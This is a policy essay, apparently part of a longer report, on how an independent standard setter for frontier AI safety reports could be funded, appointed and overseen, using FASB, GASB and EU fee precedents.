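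New York's new centre avoids this dependence but may have less information. Its roughly 80 researchers will use the computers of Empire AI, a university consortium backed by about $340 million of public money and $160 million of private investment, according to Diario Libre's *Nueva York abre un centro para analizar los riesgos y la seguridad* (2026). Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* reports that the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly. Developers therefore cannot punish it by withdrawing privileged access, but it will probably learn about a dangerous model only after the public can use it.

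### Proposals for an AI standard setter

California nearly created a standard setter. As it stood in January 2026, SB 813 would have established a state AI Standards and Safety Commission, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026), which names Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification, as the bill's source. Another draft, described in a California State Assembly analysis, would have had the commission write minimum and advanced standards for audits. The signed law has no commission and gives its remaining duties to the Government Operations Agency, which can choose among standards but does not have to write any.

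The commission would have been a government body, unlike FASB. It could still have given verifiers a common standard, which matters more to a reader comparing two safety reports than whether the government wrote it.

Other proposals focus on the people who check developers. In 2022, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and three co-authors drew on the example of the PCAOB to argue for better oversight of AI audits. In 2023, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets", in which governments would license private regulators and require AI companies to buy their services. The companies would choose whom to pay, so regulators might compete by being lenient unless the government checked their results. An overseer like the PCAOB could do that checking, but it would still need a standard to judge the regulators' work against.

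### What no AI body yet does

No body maintains a common, detailed standard for AI safety reports that specifies which tests to run, how to measure the results and where to disclose failures. The EU's code comes closest, but it lets developers set many of their own thresholds, and the experts who drafted it finished their work in 2025. FASB, by contrast, has full-time members who can revise a standard when companies find a way around it.

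FASB's Emerging Issues Task Force settles narrow questions about how to apply accounting rules, but no independent body does this for AI safety reporting rules. Developers can ask DIGIT or the AI Office. Both also enforce the rules, so a company may hesitate to reveal a doubt about its own compliance.

No law makes a private body's standards for AI safety reports binding, whereas the SEC's recognition makes FASB's accounting standards binding. New York will charge developers for regulation, but no compulsory fee pays for an independent board to write AI reporting standards.

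## Who could pay for an AI reporting standard setter?

FASB collects its fee from thousands of companies, each of which pays only a small part of the total. A body that wrote reporting rules for frontier developers would have only a handful of companies to charge, and two of them would probably owe most of the money. Either one could do the body far more harm by refusing to pay, suing or going bankrupt than any single company could do to FASB.

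### How seven developers would divide the bill

Suppose an AI reporting standard setter needed $30 million a year, roughly what FASB is charging companies for 2026, and a law divided that sum among developers in proportion to their revenue. The revenue figures for OpenAI and Anthropic come from *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Axios, September 2026), which cites unnamed sources, and *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (Reuters, August 2026), which cites one unnamed source. Both figures are unconfirmed and scale up recent sales to a full year. The budget and the five smaller developers in the table are assumptions.

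| Developer | Yearly revenue | Share of the fee | Bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $70 billion | 38% | $11.4 million |
| Anthropic | $65 billion | 35% | $10.5 million |
| Each of five others | $10 billion | 5.4% | $1.6 million |
| All seven | $185 billion | 100% | $30 million |

The two largest of the seven developers would pay 73% of the fee. In the earlier FASB example, a company worth $3 trillion paid 5%. Economists often measure concentration by summing the squares of the payers' shares. Here the sum is about 0.28 and its reciprocal is 3.6, so the fee would be about as concentrated as if three or four developers split it equally.

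Better revenue figures would change the ranking of payers more than the overall distribution of payments. For example, if OpenAI's revenue were $40 billion, Anthropic would become the largest payer, at 42%.

Each company would pay a trivial 0.016% of its annual revenue, about what it takes in every 85 minutes. As with FASB's fee, a developer that opposed paying would probably be objecting to the rules.

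Concentration also makes the fee unstable. If OpenAI stopped being a frontier developer, Anthropic's share would rise from 35% to 57%, and each smaller developer's bill would rise by about $1 million. In the FASB example, a small company's bill rose by $8 when the $3 trillion company left.

Developers would also have a strong reason to argue about how to measure revenue. Some belong to groups that earn most of their money from advertising, shopping or software. Suppose one of the five smaller developers belonged to a group with revenue of $400 billion. If the formula counted the whole group's revenue, that developer would pay 70% of the fee instead of 5.4%, and OpenAI's share would fall to 12%.

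### What happened when the EU charged a few technology companies

The EU already charges a small group of technology companies for their own regulation. Under its Digital Services Act, online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users a month in the EU pay an annual fee for the European Commission's work in supervising them. Unlike FASB, the Commission enforces rules as well as making them, but the companies that pay are similar to frontier developers, and some are frontier developers themselves.

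Under its fee regulation, the European Commission estimates the cost of supervision for the following year, divides it among the services it supervises, and adjusts each service's share for its number of users. No company pays more than 0.05% of its worldwide net income for the previous year (European Commission, 2023).

The first EU fee, set in 2023, totalled €45.2 million, according to Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok launch legal case against EC over Digital Services Act* (2024). The next totalled €58.2 million. Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees* (2025) reports that Meta expected to pay €11 million for 2024, which is 24% of the first total or 19% of the second, depending on which fee Meta meant. Either way, the EU fee depends much less on Meta than the AI fee in the example would depend on OpenAI.

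Meta and TikTok challenged their first bills in court, arguing that the Commission's method was flawed and made their fees disproportionate. The dispute was largely about how to count users. Companies used different methods, and some wanted their figures kept confidential, so the Commission used estimates from two outside data firms, Sensor Tower and Similarweb, and applied one method to everyone. TikTok argued that the Commission should have used the companies' own figures.

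In *TikTok Technology Ltd v European Commission* (September 2025), the General Court accepted that the Commission could use a common method. The fee depended on each service's size relative to the others, and the Commission had good reason to doubt that the companies' figures were comparable.

The Commission lost on procedure because it had set out its method in an annex to each company's bill, when the law required a delegated act. A delegated act is a form of secondary law. Before it takes effect, the Commission must consult national experts, and the European Parliament and member states' governments can object. The Commission argued that a detailed method would need updating every year, but the judges were not persuaded.

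The judges annulled the bills but let the Commission keep the money for now, reasoning that TikTok still owed a fee for 2023 and that immediate refunds could leave the Commission unable to supervise anyone. They gave the Commission up to 12 months to correct the method, starting when the judgment became final. Two months later, Brandstätter (2025) reported in *Meta, TikTok facing EU Commission appeal against supervisory fee court ruling* that the Commission was appealing, which postpones the start of the 12 months.

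The companies kept suing, and 11 cases, including the two appeals, were pending by the end of March 2026, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). Meta and TikTok had each challenged their fees three years in a row, Google had done so for two, and Amazon, Zalando and the pornography site Stripchat had each brought one case. MLex's *Big tech's action to contest DSA supervisory fee* (2026) lists group-wide profit calculations among the companies' complaints. A revenue formula for AI developers would invite the same kind of dispute.

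Yet every company paid by the deadline of 31 December, and the Commission's charges for 2025 came to €54.8 million. A compulsory fee on a few powerful companies can therefore bring in money on time, even from companies that are suing over it. But the Commission can fall back on the EU's general budget, and 11 lawsuits would be a much greater threat to a small standard setter with no other income.

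The profit-based cap would be a poor fit for AI developers, because one with huge sales that still made a loss might owe nothing. A company with €60 billion of net income cannot owe more than €30 million, while one with €100 million cannot owe more than €50,000. This problem now arises for ChatGPT, which the Commission added to its list of very large search engines in August 2026, according to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026). If OpenAI reported a loss, it could pay little or nothing for ChatGPT's supervision.

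### What a compulsory fee on developers would need

Legislators could avoid the EU's procedural mistake by putting the formula in the statute, as Congress did for FASB. The statute should define revenue, preferably using audited accounts, and say whether to count the whole group's revenue or only that of its AI business. A regulator could then calculate the bills without choosing a method that favours one developer over another.

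Charging developers a fee would take an Act of Congress in the United States, or state laws like New York's RAISE Act. A state fee would be easier to pass, but a developer could more easily escape it by threatening to withdraw its models from the state. Few developers would give up the whole American market to avoid an $11 million fee.

Under a compulsory fee, the developers could not withhold money, but they could still sue, or lobby whoever reviews the budget. Lobbying is the greater danger because seven companies can agree on a position much more easily than the 8,706 that paid FASB's fee in 2024, and lawmakers would hear from few other payers.

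The developers would also have a reasonable complaint about paying alone, because governments, businesses and the public would all use their safety reports. American broadcasters are already making a similar argument about the fees that fund the Federal Communications Commission. The Massachusetts Broadcasters Association's *MBA, SBAs file reply comments on FCC reg fees* records that in 2026 broadcasters' associations from every state asked the commission to spread its costs across everyone who benefits from its work, not just the holders of certain licences.

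### Charging people who don't have to follow the rules

The Governmental Accounting Standards Board (GASB), FASB's sister board, already gets its money from companies its standards do not govern. It sets rules for state and local governments, but its fee comes from the securities dealers who trade those governments' bonds.

Congress authorised the fee in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. FINRA, the private body that regulates securities dealers, collects a quarter of the annual fee every three months. The fee for 2026 is $15,754,700, according to FINRA's *2026 GASB Accounting Support Fee to Fund the Governmental Accounting Standards Board*. Each dealer pays in proportion to the face value of the municipal bond trades it reported in the previous quarter. A dealer with 10% of the trading would pay about $394,000 a quarter. FINRA waives any quarterly bill below $25 and charges the amount to the other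 dealers.

GASB writes standards for governments, but bond dealers pay the fees that fund it. One explanation is that financial regulators have no authority over the governments that issue bonds. Bond Buyer's *Dealers Urge SEC to Delay GASB Fees Pending GAO Study* reported this as market speculation, and quoted an official from the issuers' side who thought that charging governments directly would be politically sensitive.

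This arrangement protects GASB from those most likely to resent its standards. A city that dislikes a rule on reporting its pension debts cannot cut GASB's income. Bond dealers can do little about the fee either, and they have less at stake in the rule. Under the law, collecting the fee also gives neither FINRA nor the SEC any say over GASB's budget or agenda, so GASB's fee is better protected than FASB's.

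Before the fee began in 2012, the dealers' main trade association called it an "unfair tax" and wanted to pass it on to the governments that issue bonds, according to Bond Buyer's *Market chooses sides over GASB fee plan*. FINRA lets dealers pass the cost on to customers if they disclose it properly. It estimates the 2026 fee at about half a cent for every $1,000 of bonds traded, so an investor who buys $10,000 of bonds might pay five cents.

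Critics complained again in 2026. O'Donnell (2026), in *Why critics say 'unfair' GASB fee warrants revisiting*, reports that in June a group called Truth in Accounting wrote to the SEC about its "strong concerns" over the fee and GASB's broader role. A charge of five cents on a $10,000 purchase is hard to call a serious burden, but the objection in principle has some force, since dealers pay for rules that other people follow. The best answer is that the rules benefit the dealers' customers. A briefing published by ICMA, an association of city and county managers, estimated that individuals owned about 36% of municipal bonds directly and another 33% through funds, and these investors need to know whether a city can repay them.

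For AI, the equivalent would be a charge on companies that rely on frontier models or profit from them without writing safety reports. Three groups of companies are obvious candidates.

**All listed companies.** Congress could add the $30 million to the bills that companies already get for FASB. This would roughly double each company's bill, and no company would have much leverage. Some of the most valuable listed companies build frontier models or invest in companies that do, but each would pay only a small share.

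A charge on listed companies would need a new law, because Section 109 covers only the costs of setting accounting standards. It would also be the hardest charge to justify, because a restaurant chain could fairly ask why it should pay for rules about AI safety, while an unlisted AI developer would pay nothing. Opposition from thousands of companies would also give Congress an easy reason to abolish the charge.

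**Cloud providers.** Many frontier developers rent the enormous amounts of computing power they need. A law could charge the companies that provide it, which would be easy to find. EU financial regulators similarly charge important technology suppliers to banks and insurers, such as cloud companies. The European Commission designed that fee to recover the regulators' full costs, including the cost of work they delegate to national authorities.

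But there are few cloud providers, and the largest also develop frontier models or have invested in companies that do. If three of them shared the $30 million equally, each would pay 33%. The charge would look independent of the developers, but much of the leverage would stay with the same corporate groups.

**Business users.** A levy on what businesses spend on frontier models would reach a much wider group. Raising $30 million from the $185 billion of revenue in the example would take 16 cents per $1,000 of sales. Business users' interests are also closer to those of investors than to those of regulated companies, because a hospital or bank that depends on a model has good reason to want an honest account of its failures.

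Developers would have to collect a levy on users, since they send the invoices. They would therefore know exactly how much they had collected and could be late in passing it on. Users could also avoid the levy by running models that are free to download, because there would be no sale to tax. In practice, the levy might be little more than a fee on developers.

### Taxpayers, endowments and donations

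A standard setter funded from general taxation would not depend on the companies for money. Taxpayers already pay for the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, and $30 million is a small sum for a national government. A government could easily provide that much, but it could also cut the funding without many voters noticing.

If a government funded the standard setter, ministers and legislators would gain leverage over it, because they would decide its budget every year unless a law committed the money for longer. They could attach conditions to the budget more easily than House Republicans could in 2025, when the Republicans had to go through the SEC to put pressure on FASB.

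An endowment would give the standard setter the most freedom. If it could safely spend 4% of its investments each year, it would need $750 million to produce $30 million a year. At 3%, it would need $1 billion. Developers could pay this once, by law or as a gift, and would have no later payment to withhold. If they split $750 million in proportion to revenue, OpenAI would pay $284 million, about 0.4% of its annual revenue.

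Investments can lose value, though. If a $750 million endowment fell to $600 million, 4% of it would produce only $24 million, and the standard setter would have to cut its budget by a fifth or use up capital. A developer might also donate its own shares, and then any rule that lowered the developer's value would shrink the endowment. The trustees should sell such shares immediately and should probably avoid investing in the industry at all.

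A fully endowed body would also have less reason to listen to anyone. Companies and lawmakers could not use its budget to put improper pressure on it, but an overseer could not use the budget to make a slow or careless board improve either, which would leave recognition as the main check.

Philanthropic grants are easier to get than an endowment, but they end after a few years, and donors often choose the projects they pay for, as some of the IFRS Foundation's climate donors do. A standard setter that needed to renew two or three large grants would depend on a few foundations about as heavily as it would otherwise depend on OpenAI and Anthropic. Foundations would not have to follow the standards, though those whose wealth came from AI companies could still have a financial interest in what the standards require.

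Voluntary contributions from developers are the worst choice, although they need no law and a group of companies could arrange them within weeks. In the example, either of the two largest developers could withdraw more than a third of the budget if it disliked a draft rule, far more than any single donor could have withdrawn from FASB before 2002.

The table compares the options.

| Source | Who gains leverage | Law needed | How it is most likely to fail |
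|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory fee on developers | The largest developers, through courts and lobbying | A new statute with a formula | Years of lawsuits over the formula |
| All listed companies | Congress and the SEC | An extension of the FASB fee or a new one | Congress abolishes an unpopular charge |
| Cloud providers | A few large technology groups | A new statute | The payers turn out to be developers or their investors |
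| Business users | Developers, if they collect the money | A new levy on sales | Late payment, or a move to free models |
| General taxation | Ministers and legislators | A budget law, usually every year | Cuts or political conditions |
| Endowment | The original donors, mostly at the start | None for a gift | Investment losses, or weak accountability |
| Philanthropic grants | A few foundations | None | Grants end or come with conditions |
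| Voluntary contributions | The largest developers | None | A developer stops paying over a rule |

A mixture of funding sources would probably work best. Developers could pay half of the budget through a compulsory fee, and taxpayers or listed companies could pay the other half. OpenAI's bill would then be $5.7 million, or 19% of the budget. Developers would still pay much of the cost, and neither they nor Congress could cut off all the funding at once.

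A new body will also need money before any fee begins, as FASB did, but unlike FASB it would have no reserves to draw on. A government or foundation grant that paid for the first three years in advance, with no option to cancel, would be safer than asking AI developers for the money.

### Limiting what one payer can do

A law could cap any one payer's share. With a 20% cap, OpenAI and Anthropic would each pay $6 million, and the other five developers would each pay $3.6 million to cover the rest. This would reduce the two largest companies' leverage, but the smaller ones would pay more. A developer with $10 billion of revenue would pay 0.036% of it, about four times OpenAI's rate.

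If seven developers pay for everything, the cap also cannot be lower than a seventh of the budget, or about 14%, and at that level each would pay the same $4.3 million. With a 10% cap, they could cover at most 70% of the budget. A cap below 14% therefore works only if someone else pays the rest, which is another argument for mixing funding sources.

A different kind of cap limits each bill to a share of the company's revenue. The European Commission uses one for the firms that check green bonds, along with a minimum fee that makes the regulator's income more predictable. Small firms pay no annual fee for their first three years. A revenue cap protects small companies, but it would not make funding less concentrated in AI, where the largest payers can easily afford their bills.

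An independent collection agent would keep the standard setter's staff from having to ask developers for money or chase late payments. FINRA charges GASB just $30,000 a year for this work. Billing only seven payers would be simple, so the main benefit would be keeping rule-writing separate from fee collection. A tax authority or an existing regulator could do the job.

The penalty for not paying would have to threaten something a developer values. On a bill of $11.4 million, interest at the PCAOB's rate would cost OpenAI about $1,900 a day, an amount it would earn in less than a second. The nearest equivalent to the audit ban that enforces FASB's fee would be to treat a safety report as incomplete until the developer had paid, and to forbid the release of a new model without a complete report.

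With such a strong penalty, developers need a fair way to dispute a bill. The law could require them to pay first and dispute the bill afterwards, and refund those that win through discounts on later bills. The EU's judges similarly kept the fee in place while the Commission corrected its method, but a new standard setter shouldn't have to rely on a court to do this.

A budget set for several years would give politicians and developers fewer chances to interfere. The Municipal Securities Rulemaking Board, which writes rules for municipal bond dealers, used to set its fee rates every year. In December 2025, the SEC approved a single schedule for 2026 to 2029, according to *Municipal Bond Fees Get Multi-Year Overhaul for Clarity* (PolicyRisk, 2025). A similar four-year budget for the AI body, starting at $30 million and rising by 3% a year, would total about $125.5 million, and a hostile reviewer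 would have one chance to cut it instead of four.

AI can change a lot in four years, and forecasts of a new regulator's costs can be badly wrong after one. The European Commission expected its platform supervision to cost €58.2 million in 2025 but spent €42.6 million, partly because it hired staff later than planned. It will take the €15.7 million surplus into account when it estimates its costs for 2027. An AI standard setter could do the same, and the law could allow one review halfway through the four years if costs had changed by more than, say, 20%.

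The last safeguard is a reserve large enough to replace the biggest payer's money. The Commission sent TikTok its first bill in November 2023, and the court case over it was still under appeal in March 2026. A reserve covering three years of the largest developer's payments is therefore a sensible minimum if that developer might stop paying while it sued.

| Who pays the $30 million | Largest payer's yearly bill | Reserve to cover it for one year | Reserve to cover it for three years |
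|---|---|---|---|
| Developers only, no cap | $11.4 million | $11.4 million | $34.1 million |
| Developers only, 20% cap | $6 million | $6 million | $18 million |
| Developers pay half, others pay half | $5.7 million | $5.7 million | $17 million |

Without a cap, the reserve would have to be larger than a year's budget. If OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped paying, even the $34.1 million would last only about 19 months.

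An extra 5% on each year's bills would raise $1.5 million, so building a $17 million reserve from the fee would take more than 11 years. The first grant should therefore include the reserve. The law should also allow the fee to top up the reserve, which FASB's law does not clearly do, and limit its size so that developers could not accuse the body of hoarding their money. Anything above the limit could reduce the next year's bills. The FAF is doing this for GASB in 2026, using $4.3 million of excess reserves to cover about a fifth of GASB's budget.

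## Who could appoint and oversee an AI reporting standard setter?

A compulsory fee would stop AI developers from withholding money, but an official who could choose the standard setter's members or reject its budget might still control its standards. The overseer needs enough power to correct the standard setter, and limits on how it uses that power.

Most of the plans discussed in Washington in 2026 were for a body with a broader role than setting reporting standards. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) describes a self-regulatory organisation, a private industry body that writes and enforces rules under a government agency. In July, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, called for an industry-funded standards body. *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models* (Eastland and Cook) reports that the White House was reviewing a similar plan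 that month, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop.

A body that only wrote reporting rules, as FASB does, could not approve a model or punish a company, so developers would gain less by capturing it than by capturing a regulator with those powers. The history of FASB and the IASB suggests a design in which a law lists the criteria for recognizing the standard setter, trustees appoint its board, and a public authority reviews its budget and can publicly override its standards. Each part has precedents, but nobody has tried this combination for AI.

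### A law that lists the criteria for recognition

Congress could leave recognition of a standard setter to an agency's discretion, as it did with the SEC until 2002. This is flexible, but it makes it easy to threaten the standard setter with loss of recognition, for good or bad reasons. Congress could instead name one body in the statute, which would secure its position but make it hard to replace if it did poor work.

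A government could also license several bodies and let developers choose among them. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes a government commission that licenses private organisations to write standards and audit developers every year. Developers that comply would get protection from some lawsuits. Competition might produce better methods, and the commission could refuse to renew a lenient organisation's licence. But readers could not easily compare safety reports written under different rules, and comparison is the main reason to have a reporting standard.

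Setting a list of criteria and recognising one body at a time seems the best compromise. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan U.S. House of Representatives bill on frontier AI, offers a model, although it would license organisations that check developers, not ones that write standards. An official could license such an organisation only after finding that it had "demonstrated its independence" from the AI industry, and would have to revoke the licence if a material change compromised that independence.

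For a standard setter, the criteria could be:

- It is a private non-profit that writes reporting rules and does not test models or impose penalties.
- Most of its trustees have had no job with, or significant investment in, a frontier developer for at least two years.
- Its regular income comes only from the fee and other sources that the law permits.
- It publishes drafts for comment, votes in public and explains its decisions.
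- It reviews every standard at least once every two years, because tests of AI models go out of date quickly.

The income criterion would not satisfy everyone. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argues that no money from AI companies should influence the standards that govern them, and would limit industry money to shared testing tools. Funding the standard setter only with public money would meet that requirement, but lawmakers would then decide its budget. A compulsory fee that covers half of the cost is a reasonable compromise, because developers cannot withdraw it.

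The law should also say how the body can lose recognition. The SEC can reconsider FASB's recognition without finding fault. The AI law could instead require the authority to publish a finding that the body had failed a particular criterion, then give the body a year to correct the problem. Provisional recognition for two years would let a new body start work before it received its first fee, avoiding the circular requirement that FASB faced in 2003.

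### Trustees who appoint the board

A government could appoint the board directly, as the SEC does at the PCAOB. Voters would know whom to blame for a bad choice, but each new administration could try to fill the board with allies.

Developers could elect some of the members, which would bring in expertise. Thomas would give them a minority of seats on his organisation's board, and notes that FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. He would also require each new independent governor to win the votes of a majority of the industry governors and a majority of the sitting independent ones. On a board like FINRA's, five industry governors could then block any candidate. A standard setter's members should not need the approval of the companies whose reports they regulate, though such a veto may be acceptable for an industry body that enforces its own rules.

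Separate trustees are a better choice, with one change to the FAF's system. Sitting trustees would choose their successors, but a public authority could reject a candidate within 60 days if it gave written reasons. This veto is based on the Monitoring Board's power over the IFRS Foundation's Trustees. The authority could block an unsuitable candidate but not install one of its own. A trustee would stay in office until a successor arrived, so the authority could not empty the board by rejecting everyone.

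Suppose there were 15 trustees with staggered five-year terms, so that three seats came up each year and 12 came up in a four-year presidential term. If the president's officials could choose the replacements, they could control a majority of seats within three years. If they could only reject candidates, they could delay appointments but would find it much harder to take control.

The seats should go mainly to people who depend on safety reports or know how to judge them:

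| Background | Seats |
|---|---|
| Businesses and public services that use AI, insurers and investors | 6 |
| Scientists outside the developers | 4 |
| Public health, law or financial supervision | 3 |
| Recent experience at a frontier developer | 2 |

*Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes an independent body that would publicly question AI companies. It suggests a similar mix on a smaller scale, with one person each from AI safety research, public health or a similar field, institutional investment, law or supervision, and an industry that uses AI.

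A board that starts out balanced may not stay that way. The Council on Foreign Relations warns of "composition drift" at FINRA, where changes in public members' outside interests can shift the board's priorities. An investor who seemed independent in 2027 might own a large stake in an AI developer by 2029. Trustees should declare their interests every year and leave if they no longer qualify for their seat.

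The trustees would appoint seven full-time board members, with one seat opening each year. Each member would serve a single seven-year term, and so would have no reason to please anyone in the hope of reappointment. Only the trustees could remove a member, and only for misconduct or incapacity. Members would also have to sell any shares in AI developers.

Good candidates will be expensive. Thomas uses $1 million a year as a rough benchmark for a high-quality AI engineer. If seven board members and eight engineers cost that much each, their pay would use half of a $30 million budget. The standard setter could save money by hiring some members who understand audits, statistics or public health better than model training.

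### Budget review without control over the standards

The authority could approve the whole budget, as the SEC does for the PCAOB and as Thomas recommends for his organisation. This protects best against waste but also gives the authority the most leverage over policy. The law could instead give the authority no role in the budget, as it does for GASB. Only the trustees would then protect developers from extravagant spending.

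A limited review would fall between the two, with three protections written into the law.

The authority could object only to a cost that was unnecessary or much higher than comparable bodies pay. It would have to name the item and explain the objection. If the budget rose from $30 million to $33 million and the authority objected to $1 million of office costs, the other $32 million would go ahead immediately.

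The authority would have 60 days to object to the budget, after which the budget would stand. A standard setter that submitted its budget on 1 October would know the outcome by 30 November, a month before the budget year began. The SEC took 56 days to clear FASB's 2025 fee but did not clear the 2026 fee until March.

The authority could not approve money in return for a change to a standard or the agenda, and the standard setter could go to court if it tried. Both would have to publish their letters about the budget, which would make it harder for an official to complain about salaries in writing while asking for a weaker rule in private.

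A later Congress could amend or repeal these protections, as it can any ordinary statute. It could remove the deadline, abolish the fee or order the authority to withdraw recognition. It could also suspend a protection for a year through a clause in a spending bill, which attracts less attention than a separate law.

Congress could stop future fees, but taking back money that the body had already received as a private non-profit might lead to a lawsuit. Congress also could not easily dismiss trustees who held their posts under a private charter. However, the trustees can change their own charter, so important rules on appointments should be in both the charter and the law.

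### An open power to override a standard

The Monitoring Board has no direct remedy for a bad IASB standard, whereas the SEC can set aside a FASB one. According to Thomas, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission can order the private body that writes electricity reliability standards to propose one on a given subject, but cannot impose consequences if the response is inadequate. The SEC, by comparison, can add to, delete or cancel the rules of self-regulatory organisations such as FINRA.

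The AI authority needs both powers. It could ask the board for a standard on a neglected subject by a set date and write its own rule if the board failed to act. It could also reject or amend a finished standard. Either way, it would have to invite public comment, publish its reasons and accept court review, as Thomas also recommends. Developers could lobby the authority, but other people would at least see the change and who had made it.

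The authority could have good reasons to use this power. Suppose the board required developers to publish the results of every test of whether their models could help someone make biological weapons. The authority might conclude that some results would help an attacker, and change the rule so that developers sent those results confidentially to the government. It could not publish every detail behind that decision, but it could explain the general reason and give the rest to a congressional committee.

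The hardest choice is whether the authority's silence should count as approval of a standard, as it would for the budget. Automatic approval would stop the authority from blocking a standard by ignoring it. But Thomas argues that the constitutional limits on giving government power to private bodies prevent a private organisation's rules from taking effect without government approval. A standard that binds developers should therefore need explicit approval, with a 90-day deadline for the decision and a right to sue the authority if it misses the deadline.

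### Who could play the SEC's part?

The SEC can make FASB's standards binding because companies already have to file their accounts with the SEC. No federal agency has the same general authority over frontier developers' safety reports, so Congress would have to create that authority or states would have to use their own.

Within the federal government, the SEC knows how to oversee private rule-making bodies, and Bessent's plan would have the new AI regulator report to it. Thomas objects that the SEC lacks the technical expertise and security clearances to judge tests for cyber or biological threats. These gaps matter less for an overseer that only reviews reporting rules, though it would still need to understand the reports. Thomas also rejects the Federal Trade Commission and the Federal Communications Commission as politically burdened, and thinks a new agency could take years to set up.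 A rival bill would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down dangerous AI systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), but that emergency power would not make the department a good judge of reporting rules.

The Commerce Department is the strongest federal candidate because it houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which already tests models. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), an early draft of what became the FRONTIER Act would have had CAISI's director license verifiers. The July bill gave that job to a new under secretary whom the commerce secretary would appoint, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

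Commerce also promotes American industry and decides which advanced chips companies may export. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings linked to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's family influenced his decisions. The inquiry has not established that they did, but the department's commercial role makes such suspicions likely. Separating the overseer from the department's trade offices would help only a little, since both would answer to the same secretary.

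A state department could act without waiting for Congress. New York's Department of Financial Services, which administers the RAISE Act, could recognise outside standards if state law allowed it. But a new governor could reverse that decision, and Congress could override the state, as the FRONTIER Act would in the form introduced. In November Trahan published an outline that would let stronger state laws remain in force, but the full text was not yet available, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

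Several states could recognise the same standards, much as many countries use the IASB's. If New York, California and Illinois did so, a developer could prepare one report for all three, and no single governor could end the standards' legal force. The states would have to avoid making their own changes, or the developer would again need three reports. Federal agencies could form a similar committee, though Thomas says such committees, including the one that monitors financial stability, have proved cumbersome.

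An international group would have the widest legitimacy. The Council on Foreign Relations expects allies to be reluctant to accept an American body funded by industry as the judge of international standards. A group modelled on the Monitoring Board could include the EU's AI Office and authorities from Britain, Japan, South Korea and the United States. But its members would have to agree, and none could make a standard binding outside its own jurisdiction. Giving foreign officials a veto over the trustees of a body that wrote binding American rules would also attract legal and political opposition.

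| Overseer | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Federal agency | Can make one standard binding nationwide | The president can redirect it |
| State department | Can act without Congress | Congress or a new governor can undo its work |
| Several states together | No single government can end the arrangement | Members may change the standards separately |
| International group | Can gain trust in several countries | Has no legal power of its own |

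A combination would be safer than any one of these. A separate office in the Commerce Department could decide on standards and review costs. A group of state authorities could approve the trustees, and foreign authorities could advise them. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes for Congress, so it probably could not make the binding decision, but it could publish its own opinion on whether the costs were reasonable. An official who wanted to cut the budget for political reasons would then have to explain why GAO was wrong.

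### An interim body without a law

Congress may not pass such a law soon. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) concludes that divided government leaves the scope and timing of any law uncertain. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that President Trump has "bristled" at measures that could hinder the industry.

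The September White House accord leaves the companies to write the standards themselves. They agreed to meet regularly to do so, and the accord sets no common test method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

An independent body could start on a smaller scale. A non-profit with a budget of $10 million a year would need a $30 million grant, paid in advance, to run for three years. Governments or charitable foundations could provide the grant, and the body would refuse money from AI developers. It would publish every funder's name and exact contribution, whereas the IFRS Foundation often publishes only a range.

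State agencies and government AI institutes could sign a public agreement to approve or reject trustees. They would not need to control the budget or endorse the standards. The agreement should let the trustees fill a vacancy themselves if the authorities do not reply within 60 days. Otherwise, the body could stall if officials lost interest.

Developers could ignore the standards but would have some reasons to use them. New York and California already require large developers to explain how they use outside standards. California is also identifying standards for its voluntary audits, and Governor Gavin Newsom has moved some of that work forward by about a year, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

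Thomas proposes a faster route. The president could use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers that exempted them from competition law. They would write testing guidelines for CAISI to approve, and the government could buy AI only from companies that followed them. Access to federal contracts would be a strong incentive, but the developers would write the first rules, and Thomas expects early participants to set norms that last.

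A voluntary body without developers in control would be weaker in other ways. It could not demand confidential information, and a company could stop following its standards once a bad test result made them embarrassing to follow. Public authorities could leave the agreement at any time. Developers might also cite the voluntary standards as a reason not to pass a law. *Who Can Say No?* proposes a body that would close after two years if no AI laboratory or investment fund took part. The interim standard setter could close after three years on the same condition, and could publish a list each year of the developers that followed each standard and those that did not.

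### How the design would handle four past troubles

No AI reporting standard setter exists, so the following thought experiment is not evidence that the design would work. It applies the design to four problems that accounting bodies have faced.

**Donors' leverage.** Under the permanent design, a developer could not offer a contribution in the hope of gaining access, as Enron considered doing in 2001, or threaten to withdraw one. The authority could not rewrite a standard for a developer in private, though the developer could still sue or lobby openly. Developers' money could not influence the interim body, but the foundations that paid for it could. Near the end of the three years, trustees seeking another grant might avoid subjects that a foundation disliked.

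Congress could use a condition in a spending bill, like the 2025 rider against FASB, to block new AI reporting standards. The standards would need the authority's approval, and the condition could bar the authority from spending money on approving them. Existing standards would continue, and so would the AI body's budget, which would stand after 60 days even without a review. Automatic approval would prevent Congress from blocking standards this way but make them easier to challenge in court. If Congress did block new standards, the board could publish them as voluntary guidance until the restriction ended, and states could choose to require them.

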